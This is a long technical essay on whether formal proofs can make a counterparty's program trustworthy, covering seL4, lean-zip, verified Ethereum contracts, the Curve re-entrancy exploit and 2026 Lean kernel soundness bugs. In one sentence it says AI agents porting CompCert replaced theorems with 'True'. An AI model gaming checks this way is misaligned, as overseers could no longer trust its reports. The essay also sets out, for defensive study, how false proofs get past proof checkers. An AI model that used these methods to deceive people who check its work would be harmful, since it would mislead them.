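Klein and colleagues list the assumptions behind their theorems. The security theorems assume that direct memory access is off, because it lets a device such as a network card copy data into memory without going through the processor or the kernel's usual checks. The table pairs the main assumptions with examples of what a dishonest owner might try.

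| Assumption | What the owner could do on purpose |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as documented | Run them too hot until they make errors |
| The startup code, about 1,200 lines, works correctly | Start a modified kernel |
| The system starts with the intended policy | Give Clerk access to Commitment's memory |
| Devices can't access memory directly | Attach a device that overwrites the minimum price |
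| Nobody learns secrets from timing or from leftover data in caches | Run a program that measures delays to work out the signing key |
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | Find an existing bug and trigger it |

Klein and colleagues consider their security assumptions reasonable for high-assurance systems, whose owners normally want the protection to work. In the bargain, the owner is the seller, whom the buyer is worried about. The theorems can protect the commitment program from the seller's other software, but not from a seller with physical access to the machine. The buyer needs either a host controlled by someone other than the seller or evidence from the hardware about what it is running.

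### A gate built on seL4

When people build something on the kernel, its theorems become one part of a longer argument. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a gate that accepts or denies web requests. Each of its eight rules specifies an address, the permitted kinds of request, a minimum role such as "operator" or "administrator", and any special permissions the user needs. The gate accepts a request if at least one rule matches and the user hasn't made too many requests recently.

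Iammongkol and colleagues wrote these conditions as a 245-line specification of a 75-byte record that holds the rules, the request and the user's role. A tool turned the specification into about 4,000 lines of C and proved, using Z3, that the code accepts a record exactly when it meets the conditions. The proof covers every possible record, so an administrator can change the rules without a new proof.

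That flexibility is convenient in a firewall, but it would make a commitment unsafe to rely on. If a price gate worked this way, the seller could change the minimum from 60 to 30 and the proof would still be valid, because it only establishes that the gate enforces its current rules. A buyer needs either a specification that includes the minimum or a proof that nobody can change the minimum.

The complete system has eight components. A request passes through three unverified ones before it reaches the verified code: a network driver, a program that decrypts the request and a network stack. seL4 is meant to prevent these components from writing to the gate's memory, but the decryption program could still alter the request. In a price gate, it could change an offer of 30 to 60. The authenticator, which identifies the user, is also unverified. If it identifies an operator as an administrator,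 the gate will work correctly but apply the administrator's rules to the operator.

Iammongkol and colleagues list nine assumptions. Six apply wherever the gate runs, including that the proof tools and C compiler are correct and that a short unverified routine copies the right bytes into the record. The other three concern seL4: its specification expresses the intended protection, the hardware works, and the unverified startup code and drivers work correctly. Iammongkol and colleagues also say they did not use the fully verified configuration of seL4. The seL4 project has since extended the proofs to more hardware, including Intel x64, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*. A buyer still has to check that a seller is using a configuration the proofs cover.

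### Two faults around lean-zip

Even a perfect host doesn't protect a program from faults in its own memory, because seL4's integrity theorem lets a program change anything under its own label. Such a fault can survive a proof, as lean-zip shows. Ten AI agents wrote this Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

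In April 2026, Gopinathan tested the library with an agent based on the language model Claude, and described the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't stop searching after reading that the code was verified. He also removed an optional link to the original C library. The agent used tools that detect invalid uses of memory and fuzzers, which run a program repeatedly on altered inputs to make it fail. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions in total, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks. Four inputs crashed the program.

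The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but reads the file in as if there were room for all n, so the data overwrites the memory beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published his account.

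The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code tried to reserve the amount of memory specified in the header without checking it against the file's size. A tiny file whose header specified several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and stop.

The runtime fault could defeat a commitment program written in Lean. If the program reads messages that state their length in a header, the seller could send it one with a false length, followed by data that overwrites the minimum price. The seller's proof would still be correct about the Lean source, because it assumes that the runtime works. Running out of memory is less useful to a deceiver, since a program that has stopped can't accept 30. But it gives the seller an excuse to answer by other means, and a proof that the program rejects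 low prices doesn't establish that the program keeps running.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked systematically for such faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results, and some undermined the verification itself.

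None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. Gopinathan likewise found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, and he points out that Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested CompCert. Defenders of verification can fairly reply that the properties that were proved did hold.

This reply is more reassuring to an ordinary user than to a counterparty. Suppose a system has ten exploitable faults on average, spread randomly through its code, and a proof eliminates every fault in nine-tenths of the code. One fault then remains on average, so an ordinary user runs into about a tenth as many problems. But if the faults are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains, and a deceiver who can find any fault that exists will succeed that often. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the unproved part would have to shrink to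 about a thousandth of the code. These figures are illustrative, and real faults tend to cluster, but they show why a proof can make a system much more reliable without making it safe to trust an opponent's copy.

The deceiver also knows which parts of the system the proof doesn't cover, because the buyer needs that information to evaluate the proof. Gopinathan's agent took less than a day of fuzzing to find a fault that affected every Lean 4 program using the same routine, and a deceiver who found such a fault could keep it secret. In a bargain, the seller may also have written the shim and have a reason to plant bugs in it, which the developers in these studies did not.

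The buyer can use the same knowledge to test the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that focuses on this boundary and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The buyer can also insist on a shim from someone other than the seller and on a simpler message format. If every offer is a single 8-byte number, the program never has to read a length chosen by the sender, so neither of the lean-zip attacks would work.

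## Ethereum contracts: a proof about bytecode and a compiler that broke a lock

On Ethereum, the seller doesn't control the machine that runs the commitment program. Ethereum is a public network of computers that keep a shared record of ownership, called a blockchain, and run programs called smart contracts. Each contract consists of bytecode, machine code for an imaginary processor called the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Every computer in the network runs the same bytecode, so the seller can't show the buyer one program and run another, as a seller could off a blockchain without attestation. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, explain that only a contract's own code can change the data it stores, and that nobody can alter the bytecode after deployment. A contract can also hold property. The seller could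 transfer a digital token to a contract that releases it only to someone who pays at least 60, so a clerk who accepted 30 by telephone would be unable to deliver the token.

### Upgrade paths

A contract can still include a way to replace its own rules, usually by splitting the work between two contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the property and passes every call to the second, which contains the rules. If the proxy reads the second contract's address from stored data that the owner can change, the owner can replace the price-60 rules with rules that accept 30. Some pools on Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, also use two contracts, but the address is part of the proxy's 45 bytes of code, so nobody can change it.

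An owner can also keep an exception without replacing any code. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) examines 3Crv, a token that represents shares in a Curve pool. Other accounts need a holder's permission to move the holder's tokens, but the minter account does not. Here the minter is the pool itself, but a deceptive seller could give the same power to his own account.

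To rule out both tricks, the buyer needs a specification that covers the contract's whole life instead of a single call:

After any sequence of calls by anyone, including the owner, the contract has never released the token for less than 60.

This isn't true of a contract whose owner can install new rules, so a seller who keeps that power can't prove it. But an upgrade path isn't necessarily dishonest, because the owner needs one to repair faults. A possible compromise is to delay new rules. If they take effect only seven days after the owner announces them, a buyer can rely on the current rules for any sale that finishes sooner.

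### The deposit contract and its Merkle tree

Anyone who wants to help run Ethereum as a validator must deposit ether, its currency, in one particular contract. Because this contract would hold a great deal of money and nobody could repair it after launch, the Ethereum Foundation paid for a proof of its correctness before it launched in 2020. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes how Park, Zhang and Rosu carried out the proof.

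The contract uses a Merkle tree to summarise all deposits in a single number, called the root. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same number. With room for four deposits, a, b, c and d, the contract hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results. The root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)), where H(x, y) is the hash of x and y together. Empty places count as 0. Changing any deposit changes the root.

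Rebuilding the whole tree for each deposit would be far too expensive, so the contract stores only one value per level, the number of deposits, and the hashes of empty branches.

| Latest deposit | Level 0 | Level 1 | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | empty | H(H(a, 0), H(0, 0)) |
| b | a (no longer needed) | H(a, b) | H(H(a, b), H(0, 0)) |
| c | c | H(a, b) | H(H(a, b), H(c, 0)) |

To compute the root, the contract starts with 0 and reads the number of deposits in binary, from right to left. At a 1, it hashes the stored value for that level with the result so far. At a 0, it hashes the result so far with the hash of an empty branch. After three deposits, which is 11 in binary, it computes H(c, 0) and then H(H(a, b), H(c, 0)). The real tree has 32 levels and room for about 4.3 billion deposits, but computing its root takes only 32 steps.

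The version of the contract that Park and colleagues received returned the wrong root when the tree was full. For example, a tree with two levels is full after four deposits. Four is 100 in binary, but the contract reads only the last two digits, 00, which are the same as for no deposits, so it returns the root of an empty tree. Park and colleagues had believed that the code was correct until they failed to prove it. Nobody could have triggered the fault in practice, because each deposit required at least 1 ether and fewer than 130 million ether existed, too few to fill the tree. The developers fixed it anyway by making the contract leave the last place empty.

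### A proof that starts from the bytecode

Park and colleagues first proved that the shortcut always gives the same root as building the whole tree. They then proved that the compiled contract, about 3,000 instructions long, carries out the shortcut correctly under KEVM, a formal model of the EVM.

They illustrate the method with a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Proving that the total is n(n + 1)/2 requires a loop invariant, and they do that proof on a simple mathematical model of the program. For the bytecode itself, they prove only what one pass of the loop does. If the machine reaches the start of the loop with total s and counter i, and i is at most n, it returns there with total s + i and counter i + 1. Since the bytecode matches the model on every pass, the result about the model also holds for the bytecode.

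This means the buyer doesn't have to trust the compiler, because the proof covers the bytecode itself, including any mistranslation or back door the compiler introduced. The buyer still has to trust the specification, the KEVM verifier and the parts of the first proof that Park and colleagues wrote by hand. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (2021) later gave a fully machine-checked proof of the algorithm.

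The contract was written in a language called Vyper, and the bytecode proof revealed several faults that the Vyper compiler had introduced. One function returned a number followed by padding that should have been all zeros but ended in a different byte, which could have confused other contracts. This fault was not visible in the source code. The compiled contract also accepted some badly formed messages. If someone sent a deposit message of 196 bytes instead of the usual 356, the contract would record a meaningless deposit and the sender would lose the money.

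Another fault concerned gas, the fee Ethereum charges for each instruction. The compiler had written a fixed amount of gas into the bytecode for one internal operation. If Ethereum later raised the price of that operation, every deposit would fail, however much the sender paid. Park and colleagues had considered only Ethereum's current rules, so they discovered this only when the contract's developers reviewed the specification with them. A seller's contract could have the same problem, because a change in the network's rules can change how the contract behaves even if nobody can change its code.

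The work took seven person-weeks, two for the algorithm and five for the bytecode. The engineers had doctorates in formal methods and more than two years' experience with smart contracts. About a fifth of the bytecode work went into repeating proofs after the developers made fixes.

The contract in use today differs from the one Park and colleagues verified. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, developers began rewriting it around April 2020 in Solidity, a more widely used language, reportedly in part because of concerns about the Vyper compiler. Engineers also verified a build of the new version, but the deployed bytecode came from a later release of the Solidity compiler. A counterparty who didn't compare the bytecode of the two builds would have relied on a proof about a different program.

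Baek has since proved that if the deployed contract starts with correct data, its data will always represent exactly the completed deposits, in order. He has not yet checked whether the live contract's data meets this condition. Ethereum now takes deposits from the contract's log without comparing them with the root. Baek proved that a single deposit produces the right log entry, but not that the log stays correct over a whole history of deposits.

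### How the Curve pools lost their lock

On 30 July 2023, attackers drained several Curve pools written in Vyper. A pool holds two or more currencies, and people who add money receive pool tokens that represent their shares. The attackers used re-entrancy. When a contract sends ether to another contract, it also runs that contract's code, which can call the sender again before the sender has finished updating its records.

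Baek reproduced the attack by running the bytecode behind three of the pools in a formal model of the EVM:

1. The attacker holds all 2,000 pool tokens and calls "remove_liquidity" to cash in 200 of them.
2. The function reads the total number of tokens, 2,000, and sends the attacker some ether, which runs the attacker's code.
3. That code calls "add_liquidity", which issues 106 new tokens. The attacker now has 2,106.
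4. The first function resumes. It destroys 200 of the attacker's tokens, leaving 1,906, and records the new total as 2,000 − 200 = 1,800.

The attacker's balance is now 106 tokens more than the pool's recorded total. In a pool with other members, the attacker could cash in the excess at their expense.

The pool's source code contained a defence against this. Its authors had marked every function that moves money with "@nonreentrant('lock')", which tells the compiler to add a lock around the function:

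```
if lock == 1: cancel the call
lock = 1
(the function's own instructions)
lock = 0
```

Functions marked with the same name are supposed to share one lock. With a shared lock, "remove_liquidity" would set the lock to 1 before sending the ether, and the call to "add_liquidity" in step 3 would fail. But the compiler gave each function a separate lock. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows the decompiled code, in which "add_liquidity" uses storage location 0 and "remove_liquidity" uses location 2. "remove_liquidity" set location 2 to 1, but "add_liquidity" checked location 0, which still held a 0, so it ran.

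Vyper's developers explain that they made the mistake while fixing an earlier one. Version 0.2.14 sometimes stored a lock in the same place as other data. In version 0.2.15, they rewrote the code that assigns storage locations and accidentally removed the check for whether a lock of that name already had a location. Their tests didn't try to re-enter one function from another, so the fault remained in three releases between July and November 2021. Version 0.3.1 fixed it, but the developer who wrote the first part of the fix thought the compiler was only wasting storage. The developers didn't realise that existing contracts were in danger and didn't warn the contracts' owners.

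The faulty code behind the three pools went into use on 26 July 2021 and stayed in use for two years. For the last 20 months of that period, anyone could have worked out the problem from the published fix, but a new compiler could not repair contracts already running.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported losses of $52 million soon after the attacks. Baek, using estimates for each of the three pools, puts their combined loss at about $37 million. Some people took money to protect it, and CoinDesk (2023) reported on 7 August that attackers and rescuers had returned more than 73 per cent of the funds.

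### What a counterparty could have known

If someone had examined one of these pools before July 2023 to decide whether to put money in it, the result would have depended on how they examined it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the source | The functions share a lock, so the pool looks safe |
| Prove the source correct and trust the compiler | The proof succeeds |
| Test whether a function can re-enter itself | The lock works |
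| Test whether one function can re-enter another | The second call succeeds, which reveals the fault |
| Read the decompiled bytecode | The two functions use different locations, which a careful reader may notice |
| Try to prove that the bytecode prevents re-entry | No proof exists |

An auditor might have used any of these methods, so a counterparty could learn little from a favourable audit unless the auditor stated which one. As with the GCC bug, a deceptive seller could have chosen version 0.2.15 on purpose and invited the buyer to have the correct source audited.

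A bytecode proof would have helped only if its specification covered re-entry. Each of the pool's functions might satisfy a specification of what it does when uninterrupted and still allow re-entry. For a later version of the pool, compiled with Vyper 0.3.7, Baek proved a property that does cover re-entry. While any of five functions that change the pool holds the lock, no direct or indirect call from it can start any of the seven protected functions. The theorem makes no assumption about how other contracts behave, so it also covers contracts written by an attacker.

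### Compilers with proofs

A verified Vyper compiler could also have prevented the attack if its formal definition of Vyper had treated locks with the same name as one lock. A compiler that separated them would then have lacked semantic preservation, the property proved for CompCert. Vyper's developers listed a language specification among their plans only after the attack.

No verified compiler covers the whole path from Solidity to bytecode either, although several projects cover part of it. The standard Solidity compiler can translate a program into Yul, a simpler language, optimise the Yul code, and then turn it into bytecode. *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (2025) defines Yul's generic core and a small part of its EVM instructions, and proves some of the transformations correct.

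By October 2026, two verified compilers, one by powdr and one named Solidus, could translate Yul into bytecode. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* introduces Solidus as a project in which people use language models to write the proofs. Anyone may propose a change that makes compiled contracts use less gas, and Paradigm counts it as a record if it saves at least 0.1 per cent and the compiler's correctness theorem still passes the check. However, the ordinary Solidity compiler still translates Solidity into Yul, and a seller could exploit a bug in that step.

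Solidity is hard to define once and for all because the meaning of its code has changed between versions. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou point out that before version 0.8, a sum that was too large wrapped around, whereas now it cancels the call. The surcharge trick from the C example could therefore work under an old compiler but not a new one.

Other projects don't write contracts in Solidity. The verified compiler DeepSEA has its own source language, and so does Verity, though Verity still relies on the unverified Solidity compiler for the last stage. In *evm-smith*, leonardoalt used no compiler and had an AI system write 86 bytes of bytecode and a Lean proof that the contract can always pay what it owes.

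DeepSEA also illustrates a risk specific to contracts. Many contracts use a hash to decide where to store each person's balance, so a proof must show that two balances never share a location. DeepSEA assumes as an axiom that different inputs always have different hashes, and acknowledges that this is false. If the axiom covers inputs of every length, it is contradictory, because there are more possible inputs than hashes, and a deceptive seller can use it to prove anything. Baek avoids the axiom. Where his proofs need separate locations, he states as a condition that those particular locations differ.

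### The cost of a proof in 2026

Language models have made it practical to prove the bytecode of individual contracts, whichever compiler produced it. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built EquiVM, a Lean system in which an AI agent drafts a readable specification and then proves that the bytecode follows it. Agents completed proofs for 35 real contracts. For nine of the larger ones, the specification took one to five hours to write and the proof took six to 35 hours. Four of these needed no human help after the first instructions. When the source of one contract changed, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours, while the original proof had taken 18.

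EquiVM's proofs don't cover gas or log entries. They also rely on Lean's compiler for some large calculations, which adds that compiler to the trusted base. The agents worked on copies that the researchers had compiled themselves, so a counterparty must still compare the bytes with those on the blockchain.

Baek worked from the deployed bytecode. An untrusted program proposes a structured reading of it, which serves as a certificate, and Lean's proof kernel checks that certificate against the bytes. AI agents wrote the proofs for eight contracts in 15 days. Baek estimates he spent 60 to 75 hours, and his share of the AI subscriptions came to about $235. That averages eight or nine hours and about $29 per contract, but he was building on months of earlier work and didn't measure how much computing the agents used.

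He also proved that some transactions will succeed. This matters because a contract that cancels every call would also never sell below 60. For WETH9, a contract that exchanges ether for a token and back, he derived a formula for the gas a withdrawal needs. The formula exactly matched all 3,748 real withdrawals he could compare it with.

Baek found it harder to make sure the theorems were stated correctly than to get them proved. In an earlier version of one theorem, about the exchange Uniswap, the agents had matched other contracts' responses to calls in a way that could use the wrong balances. He corrected this but found no satisfactory way to rule out similar mistakes.

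Even at these prices, few buyers would pay for a proof to save 30 on one purchase. But a proof about bytecode holds wherever the same bytes run. Baek's theorems about Uniswap cover the code of 524,109 trading pairs. Sellers could similarly share one proved contract that fixes its minimum price at deployment, and each buyer would only have to check that the contract's bytes match the proved ones and that the minimum is 60.

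## The false proofs that Lean and Rocq accepted in 2026

If many sellers shared one proved contract, all their buyers would depend on the same proof checker. Baek's theorems, the EquiVM proofs and the Lean version of CompCert already depend on a single program, Lean's proof kernel. Between July and September 2026, several people found ways to make it accept false statements, mostly with the help of AI.

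### Proofs as hostile input

Lean users rarely write out every step of a proof. They call tactics, programs that search for steps and assemble them into a complete formal proof, which the proof kernel then rechecks. Rocq works in much the same way. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, notes that a finished proof is ordinary data, so its recipient can store it, give it to a second checker, or alter it to test whether the checker detects the change.

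This arrangement protects well against mistakes, since a buggy tactic usually produces a faulty step that the proof kernel rejects. But an attacker can target the kernel itself, because anything it wrongly accepts counts as proved. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental errors, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A user can rely on the blue check marks that Lean's editor shows beside accepted theorems if the proof is honest, but a buyer should treat every seller's proof as malicious.

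### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is a famous open problem. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of it, produced with AI assistance. The disproof had no missing steps, and Lean accepted it.

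On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so the fault was not specific to the Collatz conjecture, and a seller could have used it to prove that the fake program rejects an offer of 30. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released version 4.32.2 the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then wrote an account of the episode. skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

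Lean's proof kernel had skipped a type check. Lean users can define new types of data, and one type can appear inside another, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The proof kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. Parameters that had no effect on the stored data disappeared in the rewriting, so the proof kernel never checked whether they were valid. Lean checks proofs by checking types, as Necula and Lee did for their filters, so this one skipped check was enough to let a false proof through.

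De Moura calls this a bug in the implementation rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because an earlier stage makes the check that the kernel lacked. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity as medium. That rating is reasonable for a mathematician who checks only her own work, but the fault meant that a buyer who relied on Lean's proof kernel alone could not trust any proof from a stranger.

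### Why comparator accepted the false proof

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. It builds the seller's file in a sandbox, exports the proof as text and compares its statement with one the buyer wrote. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the definitions must match too, and the proof may use only the axioms the buyer permits. Comparator then gives the exported proof to Lean's proof kernel and, if the buyer wishes, to nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

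The export to text defeats some attacks by itself. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that contained a malformed number. In the proof kernel, this number was neither greater than a certain other number nor less than or equal to it. Two other checking tools accepted the proof because they read Lean's compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator exported the number as ordinary digits, and the proof then failed. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained that a compiled file goes straight into the checker's memory, so a checker should never load one from an attacker. He described comparator as a judge that nobody could trick without finding a real bug in the proof kernel.

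Running the seller's code separately from the proof kernel also protects the buyer. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit it only with code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to fake a proof. The bug didn't affect Comparator, which runs such code separately from the kernel.

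The Collatz disproof relied on the kind of bug Böving had described. The false proof survived the export, and comparator passed it to the proof kernel, which accepted it. No sandbox can prevent this, because the attack is in the proof that the checker has to read.

### A second checker with a different fault

Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's proof kernel skipped, but Kumar's original proof still passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version had an unrelated fault and didn't verify the name of a type at one kind of step. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. The same file got past both checkers because the part that Lean's kernel never checked contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

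Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. In either case, an attacker can fool two checkers by finding a fault in each and combining them, even if the checkers have no fault in common.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its code for these definitions was translated from the official code. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent proof kernel still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Updating would not have protected a buyer in early July, when the newest versions of both still had their faults.

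### More faults by September

Lean released version 4.33.0 on 10 August 2026. Its release note lists twelve changes to the proof kernel and marks two of them as fixes for soundness bugs that affected comparator. One of these bugs was the July fault, and the other was new.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False in Lean, which Lean's developers blocked in version 4.34.0. According to the release note (2026), each requires deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check untrusted proofs.

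The first involved the proof kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. If the kernel had found that a equals b and b equals c, it recorded that a equals c. This inference is valid, but the kernel's equality test can miss some equal pairs, so its result for a and c could depend on earlier comparisons. An attacker could use this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a faulty rule.

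The second involved the distinction between proofs and data. In Lean, all proofs of the same statement count as equal. If someone could extract the number 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same statement, it would follow that 0 = 1. The proof kernel therefore has to determine whether a value is a proof before it allows anyone to extract data from it. When it couldn't determine this, it should have rejected the input, but it treated the value as if it were not a proof.

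The third was in the Lean runtime, where Gopinathan had earlier found the overflow that affected lean-zip. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory. A large enough count wrapped around, so the proof kernel could use memory that the runtime had already released.

The table lists the five faults that an attacker could exploit through the proof alone.

| Fixed in | Fault | Lean's proof kernel | nanoda |
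|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Some type parameters not checked | Accepts a false proof | Accepts it only through a separate, older fault |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Some types not recognised as possible statements | Accepts a false proof | Rejects it |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Equality answers depend on earlier questions | Accepts a false proof | Rejects it |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Data extracted from a proof | Accepts a false proof | Accepts it |
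| 4.34.0, 14 September | Reference count wraps around | Accepts a false proof if at least 18 GB of memory is free | Unaffected |

The fourth row is the most worrying for a buyer who runs both checkers, since one fault was enough to defeat both.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside Lean's proof kernel that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. To save time, Lean can run compiled code as part of a proof and accept the result without checking it. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code did not match the logical definition. When the position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Anyone who used both in one proof could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's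 Last Theorem.

Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside this theorem, but a user who listed its axioms would have seen an extra one. Lean adds such an axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code, and comparator rejects the proof unless the buyer has permitted the axiom. A buyer who refuses every such axiom will also reject some honest sellers, because EquiVM's proofs use compiled code for large calculations.

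The problem also affects Rocq. Stérin used AI to search for false proofs in Rocq and Lean. Böving suspects that an attacker could adapt the malformed-number trick to Rocq, whose proof kernel also relies on other code to build its objects properly.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A deceiver can avoid the proof kernel's defences altogether by giving the buyer a correct proof of a misleading statement, the problem that Pollack raised in 1998 and Wiedijk took up again in 2012. Redefining the "<" sign is one method. Another is to hide an assumption far above the theorem:

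```
assume 60 < 30
(two thousand lines of other definitions)
theorem: for every history h and every price p < 60,
         respond(h, p) = REJECT
```

The assumption becomes part of the theorem, which now states only that the program rejects low prices if 60 is less than 30. This can be proved about any program, including the fake. A list of axioms doesn't reveal the trick, because an assumption inside a theorem isn't an axiom. In a Lean discussion about AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) mentions contradictory assumptions like this as a simple way to make a proof look believable, though he had rarely seen them used.

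An extra axiom is easier to detect but just as dangerous. Rute estimates that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A buyer who might be dealing with a deceiver should be stricter, since one false axiom can be enough to prove anything. Comparator's standard settings permit three axioms, all part of Lean's usual logic.

The buyer can prevent this by writing the statement. Comparator then compares every definition that the statement depends on, so a changed "<" sign or an added assumption causes a mismatch. It would also have caught the theorems that the AI agents replaced with "True" while moving CompCert to Lean, if the expert had written the original statements in a separate file. In an earlier discussion of such tools, Rute argued that a failure to match statements correctly should be as alarming as a bug in the proof kernel.

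The buyer's statement has to mention the seller's program, which gives the seller another way to cheat. Comparator lets the buyer leave a definition blank for the seller to fill in, but then checks little more than its name and type. Lean's developers warn about this with an example in which someone asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and leaves the answer blank. A solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true. If a buyer leaves the definition of "respond" blank, the seller can fill in the honest program, prove the theorem about it and run the fake.

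The buyer must therefore put the exact program into the statement. Pasting the seller's Lean source into the buyer's file would be risky, because Lean source can change notation and run code. It is safer to include the program as plain data, such as the bytes of its binary, and a processor definition from someone the buyer trusts. The proofs about Ethereum bytecode already take this form. The buyer also must not build the seller's files before running comparator, because hostile code in them could alter the buyer's statement.

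### Why a price rule needs only a consistent logic

The buyer also has to trust the logic itself. FairBot needed a sound logic, because a deceiver could exploit one that was merely consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The price-60 rule requires less. Suppose the logic can do ordinary arithmetic and proves that the program never accepts a price below 60:

1. If the claim were false, there would be some history and some price below 60, say 30, for which the program accepts after a certain number of steps, say 1,000.
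2. Running the program for 1,000 steps is a finite calculation, and the logic can prove the result of any finite calculation.
3. The logic would therefore prove that the program accepts 30.
4. It would also have proved that the program never does so, which is a contradiction.

A consistent logic therefore can't prove the claim if the claim is false. The buyer only has to believe that Lean's axioms about infinite sets don't contradict each other, not that they are true.

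Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use logicians' names for the two kinds of claim. A Π1 claim is that every case passes some finite check, so one failure refutes it but no finite list of successes establishes it. A Σ1 claim is that at least one case passes, so a single example establishes it. The price rule is Π1. In the FairBot example, the deceiver's program cooperated only if a proof of "0 = 1" existed, and the claim that one exists is Σ1. The false axiom asserted that such a proof existed without giving one, so no finite calculation could contradict it.

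The same difference affects other commitments. A promise never to do something is usually Π1, but a promise that the program will eventually deliver the goods isn't, so a consistent but unsound logic might prove it about a program that runs forever without delivering them. A deadline solves this, because anyone can check with a finite calculation whether the program delivers within a million steps. The original specification, that the program always answers REJECT, also needs a deadline, since it promises an answer.

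Kang and Kim add that the parties must settle on the logic before they know which statement they want to prove. Otherwise, the seller could choose a logic that proves whatever the sale requires.

Consistent written rules don't protect the buyer from the faults of 2026. In July, the program that applied Lean's rules accepted a proof of False, although the rules themselves were not at fault.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

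A proof can also show that a checker follows its rules. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes how to build such a checker in stages. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Each later level also accepts some larger steps, which shorten proofs, and comes with a proof that these larger steps are sound. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of a full theorem prover.

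Candle, the verified checker for HOL Light, is proved correct down to its machine code. MetaRocq does something similar for a large part of Rocq's logic, but assumes that calculations in that logic always finish. Some such assumption is unavoidable because of the same Gödel theorem that made a stronger logic necessary for PrudentBot. Verifying a checker for Lean could show that it applies Lean's rules correctly, which would have ruled out the July fault. A proof about the kernel's source code would still have missed the reference-count fault, which was in the runtime underneath, but Candle's approach covers that layer too.

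Another checker has to confirm the proof that the verified checker is correct, and that other checker may have bugs too. Relying on it for this proof is less dangerous than relying on it for the seller's proof, for the reason Monniaux and Boulmé gave in CompCert's case. With a verified checker, the buyer relies on a proof by people who want it to be right to check a proof by a seller who may not want that.

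### Open testing and a single bargain

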